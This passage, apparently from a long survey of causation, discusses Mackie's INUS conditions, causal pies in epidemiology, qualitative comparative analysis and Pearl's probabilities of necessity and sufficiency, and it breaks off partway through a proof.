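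- C: it is five o'clock.
- A: the Manchester hooters sound.
- B: the London workers leave.
- D: something else sets off the Manchester hooters, such as a test.
- E: something else makes the Londoners leave, such as a fire drill.

If we treat the working equipment in both cities as part of the causal field, A occurs if and only if C or D does, and B occurs if and only if C or E does. Suppose that the Manchester hooters sound and that nothing else has set them off.

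1. The hooters sound (A), so either it is five o'clock or something else has set them off (C or D).
2. Nothing else has set them off (not D), so it is five o'clock (C).
3. At five o'clock the London workers leave (B).

So "A and not D" is sufficient for B. It is minimal because neither part is sufficient alone, since "not D" is also true at three o'clock, when nobody leaves, and A might occur then in a test. It is not necessary, because a fire drill could also send the Londoners home. The sounding of the Manchester hooters is therefore an INUS condition of the Londoners' leaving, and on an ordinary day its cluster is complete. Andreas and Günther (2024) point out in *A Regularity Theory of Causation* that a joint effect of this kind also passes the NESS test, a similar test that the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed for court cases.

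Mackie's requirement that no cluster without the cause be complete does not solve the problem. "C" and "A and not D" are both complete at five o'clock, and neither includes the other, so the requirement would rule out both five o'clock and the hooters as causes.

### Causal priority

Mackie concluded that a cause must also be causally prior to its effect. He did not want to define this as coming earlier in time, because he thought an effect could at least conceivably precede its cause. That definition would not rule out the hooters either, since they sound before the Londoners leave. He also could not define it by saying that we control the effect by controlling the cause, since that presupposes that our action causes the thing we control. In 1965 he mentioned Karl Popper's suggestion that a stone dropped into a pond explains the ripples that spread from it. Ripples closing in on a point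 would instead need many coordinated sources, and only some other single event could explain the coordination.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mackie's book offered a rough test by which one event is causally prior to another if someone could in principle have prevented the second by preventing the first. Silencing the Manchester hooters would not keep the Londoners at work, so the hooters fail this test. Mackie's final version did not refer to people and required, roughly, a time at which the cause was already fixed and the effect was not. Once it is five o'clock and the equipment is working, both the hooters and the Londoners' departure are fixed, so neither is prior to the other.

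But if every event has been fixed since the beginning of the universe, no event is ever fixed while another is still open. According to *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, Mackie accepted that his concept would not apply in such a world, remarking that too much causation "destroys one of its own most characteristic features". This is a serious weakness, because people distinguish the Manchester hooters from the London ones without first settling whether the universe is deterministic. Mackie did not think his analysis succeeded.

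### Pruning the list of causes

Later writers tried to find the direction of causation in the regularities themselves. In "(C₁ and C₂) or D₁ if and only if E", each cluster guarantees the fire, but we cannot infer from the fire which cluster occurred. Gerd Graßhoff and Michael May proposed in 2001 that we can use this difference to distinguish cause from effect. Their proposal requires every effect to have at least two alternative causes, because "C if and only if E" is equivalent to "E if and only if C". Andreas and Günther consider this assumption true of our world, but they would like a theory that also covers imaginary worlds in which some effects have only one possible cause.

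The hooters need a further step. Since "A and not D" is sufficient for B, we can truly say that the Londoners leave if and only if

(A and not D) or C or E.

In *Regularity Theories Reassessed*, Baumgartner adopts Graßhoff and May's solution of pruning this list as well as the clusters in it. A list contains something redundant if a shorter one would still cover every case in which the effect occurs. The Londoners leave in six kinds of case.

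| Case | C: five o'clock | D: hooters set off otherwise | E: drill in London | A: hooters sound | A and not D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | no | no | yes | no | no |

We must keep C and E, because only C covers case 2 and only E covers cases 5 and 6. But we can drop "A and not D", because C or E holds in every row. This leaves "C or E", which contains the real causes and leaves out the Manchester hooters. The same method removes the fire from the causes of the short circuit. Once the list includes worn insulation and everything else that produces short circuits, we can drop "a fire and no overturned stove".

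Pruning depends on having the right factors on the list. An investigator who had not thought of the time of day would find that "A and not D" was always followed by the Londoners' leaving, and would have no reason to remove it. To cover the departures this left unexplained, such as case 2, the investigator would add "or something else" to the list. The investigator could remove the hooters only after identifying C as that something else. Baumgartner therefore requires that a cause stay on the pruned list no matter how many more factors we add.

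The added factors must be suitable, which excludes factors that are logically tied to the others or are parts of them. No investigation can check every possible addition, so the definition does not let us be certain that something is a cause. May found an earlier warning sign, which is that the parts of a spurious cluster cannot all be absent together. For example, if the Manchester hooters are silent, nothing else has set them off, so A and "not D" cannot both be absent.

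Pruning also removes indirect causes. Worn insulation helped cause the fire, but it drops out of the list for the fire once the short circuit is included. Baumgartner counts something as an indirect cause if a chain of direct causes leads from it to the effect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Baumgartner and Falk (2023) identified a problem for Baumgartner's theory and proposed to solve it by assuming causal uniqueness. Some assumption of that kind seems necessary, because pruning can produce more than one list. Suppose that a lamp lights when exactly one of two switches is up, and also when both are up and a key is on. Two combinations cover the cases with one switch up and the other down. For the remaining case, we can add either "the first switch is up and the key is on" or "the second switch is up and the key is on". Both resulting lists are true and neither can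 be shortened, so the regularities do not determine which combination belongs.

### Backup causes

In *Mackie Remixed*, Strevens (2007) argued that Mackie's account handles backup causes better than Mackie realised. In Strevens's example, a prince breaks a jar by throwing a cannonball at it, while the sultan's mother stands ready to throw another if he fails. The jar would have broken even if the prince had not thrown. But his throw, the ball's clear path, the jar's position and the laws of physics together guarantee that the jar breaks, and the other conditions alone do not, so on Mackie's account his throw is a cause.

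The mother's readiness does not qualify in the same way, because the cluster in which her ball breaks the jar includes her throwing it, and she did not throw. If she throws just after the prince, her cluster still fails, because the jar is no longer in place when her ball arrives. Every condition in a cluster must actually hold, which excludes most backups. Strevens drops the requirement that no other cluster be complete, so if two people each throw a deadly weapon at the same moment, both throws qualify at first. He explains why people hesitate over such cases by removing unnecessary detail from the clusters, which then describe a single throw that could be either person's.

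Mackie had been less consistent. In 1965 he counted two criminals as the cause of a crime even though their boss would otherwise have sent others. In his book he held that such criminals produced the crime but did not cause it in the full sense.

One backup does pass Mackie's test. Suppose the mother resolves to break the jar if it is still whole in ten minutes, and is certain to succeed, but the prince breaks it first. Her resolution guaranteed that the jar would be broken within about ten minutes, whatever the prince did. It is therefore a non-redundant part of a set of true conditions sufficient for the breaking, even though she never threw anything.

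Baumgartner's theory runs into a different difficulty with backups. If we consider only three factors, the jar breaks if and only if the prince throws or the mother is ready. This is true and nothing in it is redundant, so it would make her readiness a cause. To get the right answer we have to add the steps in between:

- The prince's ball hits if and only if he throws.
- The mother throws if and only if she is ready and the prince does not throw.
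- The jar breaks if and only if the prince's ball hits or the mother throws.

Since the mother did not throw, no unbroken chain leads from her readiness to the breaking. In a later paper, Andreas and Günther argue that Baumgartner must assume that the description is complete, because otherwise an overlooked step could always change the verdict. But the first line of this description lists only one cause of the hit, so it does not show which is the cause and which is the effect. Baumgartner would settle this by adding another possible cause of the hit, but a complete description leaves none to add.

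The theory therefore cannot both reduce causation to regularities and apply to the standard cases. To apply it, Baumgartner has to take the direction of one-cause links for granted. Andreas and Günther found that their own earlier theory had the same problem. They are optimistic about solving it by treating each simple description as an abstraction from a larger one in which every effect has several possible causes, but they have not worked out this solution.

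### What plain logic leaves out

Strevens also describes a trick that makes any event an INUS condition of any other. Suppose a sultan dies because the vizier poisoned his wine, and a eunuch happened to sneeze earlier. Take a minimal set of conditions that guarantees the death, and replace "the vizier poisoned the wine" with two statements: "the eunuch sneezed" and "either the eunuch did not sneeze or the vizier poisoned the wine". Both are true, and together they imply the poisoning, so the new set still guarantees the death. Without the statement that the eunuch sneezed, the set no longer guarantees it, so the sneeze is a cause of the death by Mackie's definition.

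A reply that bans either-or conditions needs an account of which statements describe genuine events. Baumgartner's restriction on suitable factors seems to help, since the either-or statement is logically tied to the sneeze and the poisoning.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim and the computer scientist Judea Pearl raised the underlying objection that logic alone cannot distinguish a stable mechanism from a passing fact. "This poison kills people who drink it" describes a mechanism that would work on other occasions. "Either the eunuch did not sneeze or the vizier poisoned the wine" merely happens to be true, and would have been false if the vizier had changed his mind. In a logical derivation, though, both are just true premises. Logic also does not give causation a direction, as the thunder and lightning case showed.

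Strevens repairs the account by requiring causal sufficiency, meaning that the conditions must imply the effect and each step of the derivation must correspond to a causal process described by the laws of physics. No such process leads from the sneeze to the poisoning, from the Manchester hooters to the London workers, or from the mother's resolution to the prince's throw, so the repair excludes all three. But it takes facts about causal influence for granted, so it no longer explains causation in non-causal terms.

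Strevens accepts this because he thinks the INUS test is for picking out which influences made a difference to an outcome. We already know from physics that a bystander's gravity has some tiny influence on a dying man. The test is used to determine whether that influence made a difference to whether he died.

In their later theory, Andreas and Günther also take direction as given. They write each regularity with the effect on one side and its causes on the other. To find out what follows from an event, they delete the regularity that has that event as its effect and assert that the event occurred. In the hooters example, they would delete "A if and only if C or D" and assert A. The argument from Manchester to London then fails at its first step, because we can no longer infer the time from the sounding of the hooters.

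## Combinations of conditions in epidemiology and social science

Epidemiologists and social scientists also describe causes with formulas like Mackie's, in which any one of several clusters of conditions is enough for an effect. Epidemiologists turned to such formulas after trying the simpler idea that a disease has a single cause that is both necessary and sufficient for it.

### Koch's postulates and healthy carriers

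In the late nineteenth century the German physician Robert Koch set out to show that certain microbes cause diseases and do not merely accompany them. Evans (2022), in *How to gain evidence for causation in disease and therapeutic intervention*, translates the passage in which Koch stated what an investigator must prove:

1. The microbe is present in every case of the disease.
2. It does not also occur in other diseases as a harmless passenger.
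3. After the investigator has isolated it and grown it repeatedly in pure culture, it can produce the disease anew.

Requirement 1 is that the microbe be necessary for the disease. The other two test whether it is sufficient, because a sufficient microbe would never be harmless and would make a healthy animal ill if given to it. Koch inoculated some animals and kept nearly identical ones for comparison, much as Galileo compared the same wax with and without its grain of lead.

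In 1884 Koch announced that he had grown a comma-shaped bacterium from the stools of cholera patients and had not found it in people whose diarrhoea had other causes, according to *Lessons from cholera & Vibrio cholerae*. He later found the bacterium in healthy people too, and had to give up the demand that it occur only in the sick. A medical journal's note on the word *Carrier* (1915) mentions a prison in Manila where 84 of 2,400 prisoners carried the cholera bacterium and only 4 of the 84 later developed the disease.

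Healthy carriers show that the bacterium is not sufficient for cholera, but it may still be necessary. They are also consistent with the inoculations, since an animal's falling ill shows only that the microbe was enough to cause illness in that animal in its condition at the time. Even a pure culture may contain more than one factor. Evans points out that the cholera bacterium makes its harmful toxin only if a certain virus has infected it, and Koch could not have seen the virus through his microscope.

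Many diseases do not have even a necessary microbe. *Causal models in epidemiology* treats smallpox, which never develops without its virus, as an exception.

### Causal pies

In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed a model that allows for causes that are neither necessary nor sufficient. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions and events, called component causes, that inevitably produces the disease. Epidemiologists draw a sufficient cause as a pie with one slice for each component, and the disease begins when the last component is in place. A component is in effect an INUS condition. Most diseases have several sufficient causes, and a component may belong to one, some or all of them.

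For example, a man injures his head and never fully recovers his balance. Years later he falls on an icy path and breaks his hip. The pie for this fracture includes the old injury, the ice, his shoes, perhaps a strong wind, and the lack of a handrail. The components need not act at the same time, and a handrail could have prevented the fracture even if no one knew about the head injury. Researchers usually know only some of the slices, so they often draw a single slice to represent all the unknown components.

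On this model, healthy carriers have the slice for the cholera bacterium but lack another slice from every cholera pie.

### Why the shares exceed 100%

Suppose a disease has two causal pies, one containing factors A and B and the other A and C. Of 100 cases, 60 arose from A with B and 40 from A with C, and nobody had all three factors.

| If we had removed | Cases prevented | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
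| A | 100 | 100% |
| B | 60 | 60% |
| C | 40 | 40% |

The shares add up to 200% because each case needed two factors and so is counted twice. If each case had needed five factors and we had listed them all, the shares would add up to 500%. A belongs to every pie, so it is necessary and its share is 100%.

Each factor's share also depends on how common the others are. If a campaign against B halves the cases that come from A with B, 70 cases remain. B's share falls to 30 out of 70, or 43%, and C's rises to 57%, although C works as before.

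Rothman and Greenland give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 people followed for a year, and assume that the differences reflect causal effects.

| | Non-drinkers | Drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1 | 3 |
| Smokers | 4 | 12 |

Among people who smoke and drink, the rate is 12. If they had not smoked, it would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases, or 75%. If they had not drunk, it would have been 4, so drinking accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%. The simplest explanation of these figures is that 1 case needs neither habit, 3 need only smoking, 2 need only drinking, and 6 need both and so count towards both percentages.

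Asking how much of a disease is "due to" a factor makes sense if we mean how many cases we would prevent by removing that factor alone, but not if we mean the factor's share of a fixed total. Scientists at the US National Institutes of Health once proposed that up to 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Critics objected that smoking, diet and alcohol already accounted for too much cancer for the figure to be that high. Rothman and Greenland reject this argument because one case can be due to both smoking and asbestos. The estimate may still have been too high, but the critics needed other evidence to show it.

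Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, traces the same mistake through well-known studies. In 1981 Richard Doll and Richard Peto published a table of the causes of US cancer deaths, with 30% for tobacco, 35% for diet and smaller figures for other factors. The best estimates added up to 97%, though Doll and Peto knew that the true shares overlap. A 1985 version of the table gave the total as "200 or more". *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research* (2026) criticises the Global Burden of Disease study, an international tally of death and illness, for still assigning each loss of health to a single cause. This falsely suggests that removing one cause would reduce the total by exactly the amount listed beside it.

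A disease cannot be divided between genes and environment when both are necessary for it. Some strains of chicken develop yellow shanks if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains, only one of them susceptible, will call the trait genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, will call it environmental. Both the genes and the corn are necessary, so each accounts for 100% of the yellow shanks.

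The two farmers disagree because each sees only the factor that varies on his own farm. Krieger finds a similar confusion between explaining variation and explaining causes in a 2015 paper by Cristian Tomasetti and Bert Vogelstein. They found that tissues whose stem cells divide more often tend to have higher rates of cancer, and that cell division accounted for 65% of the variation between tissues. They concluded that only a third of the variation in risk was attributable to environment or inheritance. In reply, Weinberg and Zaykin imagined a new carcinogen that doubles the rate of every cancer. It would cause half of all cases, yet cell division would still account for about two thirds of the variation between tissues, because every tissue's rate would rise in the same proportion.

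### The pies as counterfactuals

Rothman and Greenland's definition leaves unclear what "inevitably" means. If it means only that the disease always follows the components, causal pies have the same problem as Mackie's clusters of conditions, because they can include something that is not a cause. The sounding of the Manchester hooters, combined with the condition that only the clock sets them off, would be part of a pie for the London workers' leaving work, even though the hooters do not make them leave.

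In 2006 the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Miguel Hernán interpreted the pies through counterfactuals. *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures* (VanderWeele and Richardson, 2012) defines a sufficient cause formally. For a given list of possible causes, D_c is 1 if a person would fall ill with the listed factors set to the values c, and 0 otherwise. A set of factors is a sufficient cause for that person if D_c = 1 for every c in which all the factors in the set are present. It is minimal if no smaller part of the set meets this condition.

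The word "set" matters because it excludes the Manchester hooters. If somebody sounded them at three o'clock, the Londoners would stay at work, so the hooters do not belong to a minimal sufficient cause of their leaving. According to Pearl's *Sufficient Causes* (2019), VanderWeele and Hernán's reading also admits a factor to a pie only if it is a direct cause of the effect in a causal diagram, a drawing with arrows from causes to effects. The pies, like Strevens's version of the INUS account, therefore depend on prior facts about causal influence. Their contents also depend on the diagram. If the diagram for the broken hip includes poor balance, and the head injury acts only through poor balance, the injury no longer appears in the pie.

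In *Unraveling Causality*, Suzuki (2025) relates pies to counterfactuals for a single exposure, such as smoking. A pie may need the exposure, need its absence, or not involve it. A person is susceptible to a pie if all its slices other than the exposure or its absence are in place.

| The person is susceptible to | If exposed | If unexposed | Response type |
|---|---|---|---|
| a pie that does not involve the exposure, and perhaps others | ill | ill | "doomed" |
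| both a pie that needs the exposure and one that needs its absence | ill | ill | "doomed" |
| only a pie that needs the exposure | ill | well | "causal" |
| only a pie that needs its absence | well | ill | "preventive" |
| no pie | well | well | "immune" |

An exposed person in the second row falls ill through a pie that contains the exposure, but would have fallen ill without it. The same can happen to some people in the first row. In the example with A, B and C, a patient who had all three factors could have fallen ill through A with B, but would still have fallen ill without B. Suzuki therefore distinguishes the share of cases that removing an exposure would prevent from the share that the exposure caused. Epidemiological data cannot generally establish the second share, though they can sometimes give a minimum for it.

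Even complete knowledge of the counterfactuals may not determine the pies. VanderWeele and Richardson prove that every pattern of responses fits at least one set of pies, and usually several. One of their examples has the same structure as the lamp with two switches and a key, where two different lists of combinations were equally correct. But sometimes the data show that two factors must share a pie. Treat the cancer rates above as numbers of people out of 100,000:

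1. If everyone smoked and drank, 12 people would develop cancer.
2. At most 4 of the 12 would also develop it if they smoked and did not drink.
3. At most 3 would also develop it if they drank and did not smoke.
4. So at least 12 − 4 − 3 = 5 people would develop it only if they did both.

For those five, the completed pie must contain both smoking and drinking, because a pie without drinking would also have made them ill when they only smoked. VanderWeele and Richardson derive similar conditions for any number of factors.

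Pearl uses an example with three pies to argue that a component of a pie need not be able to produce the effect:

- A absent, B present, C present
- A present, B present
- A present, B absent, C absent

The absence of A is a slice of the first pie, but Pearl points out that removing A would never bring the effect about. If B and C are present, the effect occurs with or without A, and in every other case the effect does not occur without A. The same holds for the absence of B in the third pie.

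However, these pies are not minimal. B and C together are enough for the effect, so the absence of A is redundant, and A without C is also enough, so the absence of B is redundant. The model reduces to "B and C, or A and not C", which includes neither the absence of A nor the absence of B. In general, any component of a minimal pie can produce the effect. The other components are not sufficient without it, so there must be some situation in which they are all present and the effect does not occur, and adding the missing component then brings it about. So Pearl's example is a good reason to insist on minimal pies, but not an objection to pies that meet Rothman and Greenland's definition.

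### Qualitative comparative analysis

Engineers who design digital circuits call minimal sufficient causes "prime implicants" and have routine methods for finding them. Social scientists apply a similar method to historical cases in qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which the sociologist Charles Ragin introduced in his 1987 book *The Comparative Method*. They use it mostly for small and medium numbers of cases, such as countries or protest movements.

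Suppose a researcher wants to know why some towns built cycle networks. She records whether each of 60 towns had a campaign group, a sympathetic mayor and a government grant, then puts together the towns with the same combination.

| Campaign | Mayor | Grant | Towns | Built | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| yes | yes | no | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| yes | no | yes | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
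| no | yes | yes | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| no | no | yes | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| yes | no | no | 12 | 1 | 0.08 |
| no | yes | no | 8 | 1 | 0.13 |
| no | no | no | 10 | 0 | 0.00 |

She then chooses two thresholds. Gibson and Vann (2016), in *The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, report that researchers usually require at least two or three cases in a row, and that a recommended minimum proportion is 0.85. With a minimum of three towns and 0.85, the first five rows qualify. The first two differ only in the grant, so she merges them into "campaign and mayor". The four qualifying rows with a grant contain every combination of the other two conditions, so they reduce to "grant". The result is

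(campaign and mayor) or grant → network.

Two measures describe how well each part of the formula fits. Consistency is the proportion of cases with the condition that show the outcome. Twenty towns had both a campaign and a sympathetic mayor, and 18 of them built a network, so consistency is 18/20 = 0.90. Coverage is the proportion of cases with the outcome that have the condition. Thirty towns built a network, so coverage is 18/30 = 0.60. A consistency of 1 would make the combination sufficient among these towns, and a coverage of 1 would make it necessary.

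For the grant, consistency is 19/20 = 0.95 and coverage is 19/30 = 0.63. The two coverages add up to more than 1 because nine of the 30 towns that built a network had a campaign, a mayor and a grant, and so count towards both. Together the two parts cover 28 of the 30.

The formula also depends on what the researcher assumes about combinations that never occurred. Suppose no town had only a grant, with neither a campaign nor a sympathetic mayor. If she uses only the rows she observed, she gets "any two of the three", which researchers call the complex solution. If she assumes that a town with only a grant would have built a network, she gets the shorter formula above, called the parsimonious solution. It implies that a grant is enough by itself, though no town in the data had only a grant.

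### Formulas from random data

The sociologist Stanley Lieberson objected that QCA cannot rule out chance. He proposed shuffling the values in a data set at random and checking whether the method still returned a formula. It might, because chance alone can produce perfect scores. If half of all towns build networks for reasons unrelated to the three conditions, a row of three towns has a one in eight chance of a perfect score. With eight such rows, the chance that at least one is perfect is about two in three.

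Defenders replied that the thresholds filter out such patterns. Gibson and Vann tested this with 2.5 million runs on random data, where any formula found was spurious. They varied the number of cases from 10 to 60, the number of conditions from one to six, the minimum number of cases per row from one to six, and the consistency threshold from 0.5 to 1. Requiring one more case per row cut the odds of a spurious formula by 51%, and choosing the complex solution cut them by 56%. Each additional case in the data set raised the odds by about 3%, probably because more rows then met the minimum number of cases.

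The consistency threshold guarded against spurious formulas only in some data. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowered the predicted chance of a spurious formula from 0.5 to 0.2 when the outcome had a probability of 0.1, but slightly increased that chance when the outcome had a probability of 0.9. A consistency of 0.90 is well above the overall proportion for the cycle networks, which half the towns built, but it would be no higher than the overall proportion if nine towns in ten had built one. Gibson and Vann therefore recommend running QCA on many random data sets that match the real one in size and proportions, with the same thresholds. The share that return a formula works much like a p-value, the usual statistical measure of how easily chance could produce a result.

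Lucas and Szatrowski made the broadest criticism of QCA in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis in Critical Perspective* (2014). The political scientist Ingo Rohlfing quotes their description of QCA as a means to identify "asymmetric causal illusions", but he also notes a mistake in their first simulation. Olsen objects in a *Comment* on the article that they misinterpreted what QCA researchers mean by necessary and sufficient causes.

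In *Often Trusted But Never (Properly) Tested*, Baumgartner and Thiem reject the claim, made by some defenders of QCA, that artificial data are unsuitable for testing it. They argue that such data are essential, because a tester has to know the true causes in order to check the answer, but that all the earlier tests were defective. In their own trials, QCA was correct when it produced parsimonious solutions and incorrect when it produced the more cautious kinds. This seems to conflict with Gibson and Vann's preference for complex solutions, but Gibson and Vann measured how often the method returns a formula when there is nothing to find, while Baumgartner and Thiem tested whether the formula is true when there is something to find. A complex solution is harder to obtain by chance, but it may include conditions that make no difference.

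Errors in the data are harder to overcome. Hug (2013), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, showed that exploratory use of the method can be badly misleading if researchers ignore mistakes in how they classify cases. The simulations in *The Double Bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis* suggest that collecting more cases is not an easy remedy. The method often needs a large data set to recover even a simple causal structure, but large data sets tend to contain more errors, and the method can be very sensitive to them.

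Ruling out chance and error would not show that a formula is causal. In a year of hourly records, the sounding of the Manchester hooters would predict London workers leaving work with a consistency close to 1, even though the hooters do not cause them to leave. Random data would almost never match that consistency.

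## Necessity and sufficiency as counterfactuals, and their probabilities

The Manchester hooters can score highly for consistency because consistency is a conditional probability, P(E|C), which is how likely we should think E on finding that C has occurred. Finding that C has occurred also tells us something about the causes of C and their other effects, whereas a causal claim is about what happens when somebody makes C occur.

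### Seeing and doing

Suppose the air pressure is low on 50 of 100 days, and storms follow 80% of the low-pressure days and 20% of the high-pressure days. A barometer usually falls when the pressure is low, but it is sometimes wrong.

| | Barometer falls | Barometer stays up |
|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | 45 days, 36 storms | 5 days, 4 storms |
| High pressure | 5 days, 1 storm | 45 days, 9 storms |
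| All days | 50 days, 37 storms | 50 days, 13 storms |

A storm follows on 74% of the days when the barometer falls and on 26% of other days. But if somebody pushed the mercury down every morning, there would still be a storm on 50% of days.

Several philosophers nevertheless tried to define causes using conditional probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) counts their theories among the leading accounts of the later twentieth century, though causal models have since largely replaced them. The simplest version holds that C causes E if P(E|C) is greater than P(E|not C). Under this definition, smoking can cause lung cancer even though some smokers never develop it, but the definition also wrongly counts a falling barometer as a cause of storms. It counts storms as a cause of falling barometers too, because if C raises the probability of E, then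 E raises the probability of C.

Hans Reichenbach and Patrick Suppes therefore added two requirements. A cause must come before its effect, and no earlier factor may account for the correlation. Suppes (1984), in *Conflicting Intuitions about Causality*, uses figures on 818 people during a cholera outbreak. Of the 279 inoculated people, 276 (98.9%) escaped the disease, compared with 91.6% of the whole group. Inoculation is therefore a "prima facie" cause of escaping cholera. It would be a spurious cause if dividing people by some earlier factor, such as their water supply, showed that inoculation made no difference within any of the groups. A falling barometer is a spurious cause of a storm in this sense, because a storm follows on 80% of low-pressure days whether or not the mercury falls.

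Suppes admitted that, once the data are in, an ingenious analyst can usually invent an earlier event that makes a prima facie cause spurious by this test. He proposed to call a cause genuine only relative to a given set of concepts, which leaves open how to choose the set.

Causes can also lower the probability of their effects. The golf ball that bounced off a tree and into the hole was less likely to go in once it was heading for the tree. Salmon, in *Probabilistic Causality*, considers the reply that a precise enough description of the bounce would raise the probability again, and rejects it as an artificial device that would not cover every case. In the dice game of craps, for example, a player has almost an even chance of winning before the first throw. If the first throw is a 4, the chance drops to one in three, but the player may still win by throwing another 4 before a 7, and the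 first throw is then part of how the player won.

Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, argues that theories of this kind cannot satisfactorily explain why scientists' methods of causal inference work.

### Causal models

In *Probabilities of causation*, Pearl starts from equations. A causal model has background variables, whose values come from outside the model, and other variables with one equation each. Each equation states how its variable's value depends on the others, and it stands for a mechanism that could change while the other mechanisms stayed the same. Probabilities enter only through the background variables, because we may not know their values.

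The following example simplifies one of Pearl's. The season is a background variable and is dry for half the year.

- Sprinkler: on in the dry season, off in the rainy season.
- Rain: falls in the rainy season, not in the dry season.
- Pavement: slippery if the sprinkler is on or it rains, and otherwise not.

An intervention sets a variable to a value by replacing its equation and leaving the other equations unchanged. Pearl writes do(sprinkler = off) for turning the sprinkler off. This replaces the equation that linked the sprinkler to the season, so the state of the sprinkler is no longer evidence about the season. The equations for rain and the pavement stay the same.

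This gives different answers to three questions that are easy to confuse.

| Question | Reasoning | Probability that the pavement is slippery |
|---|---|---|
| We find the sprinkler off. Is the pavement slippery? | The season must be rainy. | 1 |
| We turn the sprinkler off. Will the pavement be slippery? | The season is as likely to be rainy as dry. | 1/2 |
| The sprinkler is on and the pavement is slippery. Would it have been slippery with the sprinkler off? | The season must be dry, so there would have been neither rain nor sprinkler. | 0 |

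The last question is a counterfactual. We cannot answer it with a conditional probability, because that would mean conditioning on the sprinkler's being both on and off. Pearl answers such questions in three steps:

1. Update on the evidence. The sprinkler is on, so the season is dry.
2. Change the model. Replace the sprinkler's equation with "off", and keep the dry season.
3. Predict. With no sprinkler and no rain, the pavement is not slippery.

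Pearl calls the first step abduction, meaning inference from the evidence to what explains it. This step carries facts about the actual case over to the imagined one. The second step stops us from reasoning backwards from the imagined change and concluding, for example, that if the sprinkler had been off, the season would have been rainy.

The effect of an intervention often agrees with what the older theories sought. If the background variables are independent of each other and no variable affects itself through a loop, then

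P(E|do(C)) = the sum, over the values z of the direct causes of C, of P(E|C, z) × P(z).

For the barometer, z is the air pressure, and the sum is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The statistician I. J. Good wanted to hold fixed the state of the universe just before the cause, and Suppes the whole past. Pearl points out that holding fixed the direct causes of C is enough. He also objects that the older theories first treat correlation as causation and then try to remove the errors, whereas in a causal model the formula follows from replacing one equation.

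### The but-for test

We can now state the but-for test exactly. Let X be 1 if the supposed cause C occurs and 0 if it does not, and let Y record the effect E in the same way. Let Y₁ and Y₀ be the values Y would take if an intervention set X to 1 and to 0, respectively. C passes the test if X = 1, Y = 1 and Y₀ = 0, with the background variables at their actual values.

This version of the test resembles the one in David Lewis's 1973 theory, the best-known counterfactual theory of causation. Lewis held that "if C had not occurred, E would not have occurred" is true if, among the possible worlds without C, those most like ours also lack E. In those worlds, the past matches ours until just before C, when a small "miracle", a local breach of our laws of nature, prevents C. Pearl's change of equation replaces the miracle and removes the need to rank worlds by similarity.

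Lewis hoped to explain why causes come before their effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his explanation relied on the many traces that events leave behind. If Gretta cracks an egg and fries it, one small miracle could have stopped her from cracking it. But without the cracking, it would have taken many miracles to keep everything afterwards the same, with the egg in the pan, the shell in the bin and the memory in her head. So worlds that share our past and differ afterwards are more like ours than worlds that share only our future. Each of Pearl's equations already has the effect on one side and its causes on the other, so his account takes the direction of causation for granted, as Strevens's repair of the INUS account does.

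### Three probabilities

In practice we seldom know the background variables, so we can only give a probability that an event passes the test. Write x for "C occurs" and x′ for "C does not occur", and likewise y and y′ for the effect. Pearl defines three quantities:

- The probability of necessity, PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | x, y). Given that cause and effect both occurred, this is the probability that the effect would not have occurred without the cause.
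- The probability of sufficiency, PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | x′, y′). Given that neither occurred, this is the probability that the cause would have produced the effect.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency, PNS = P(Y₁ = 1 and Y₀ = 0). This is the probability that the effect would occur with the cause and would not occur without it.

PN is used when an event has already happened, as when a court must decide whether smoking caused a smoker's lung cancer. To predict what an exposure would do to healthy people, PS is more suitable.

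Pearl judges whether a cause was enough for its effect by imagining that neither occurred, because producing something means bringing it about where it was absent. Lewis said that E causally depends on C if E would occur if C did, and would not occur if C did not. If both events actually occurred, the first condition is automatically true on his account, because no world is more like ours than ours is. It would hold of a sneeze and a death on the same afternoon, so it does not test whether one could produce the other.

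The wedding guests can illustrate all three quantities. Suppose we knew how each of them would have fared with and without the dish.

| | Ill only with the dish | Ill either way | Well either way | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ate the dish and fell ill | 25 | 15 | 0 | 40 |
| Did not eat it and fell ill | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Did not eat it and stayed well | 30 | 0 | 10 | 40 |

Of the 40 guests in the first row, 25 would have stayed well without the dish, so PN is 25/40, or 0.625. Of the 40 in the last row, 30 would have fallen ill if they had eaten it, so PS is 30/40, or 0.75. PNS is the proportion of all guests who would fall ill with the dish and stay well without it, which is 55/100, or 0.55. Everyone who ate the dish fell ill, so P(ill|exposed) = 1, but PS is 0.75 because ten of the guests who avoided the dish could have eaten it safely.

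### How the three are related

Pearl proves that

PNS = P(x, y) × PN + P(x′, y′) × PS.

The proof uses the fact that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. So if X = 1, then Y = Y₁, and if X = 0, then Y = Y₀.

1. Take all the cases in which Y₁ = 1 and Y₀ = 0. Their total probability is PNS. In each of them, C either occurs or does not.
2. If C occurs, then Y = Y₁ = 1, so the effect occurs too. These are exactly the cases with x, y and Y₀ = 0, and their probability is P(x, y) × PN.
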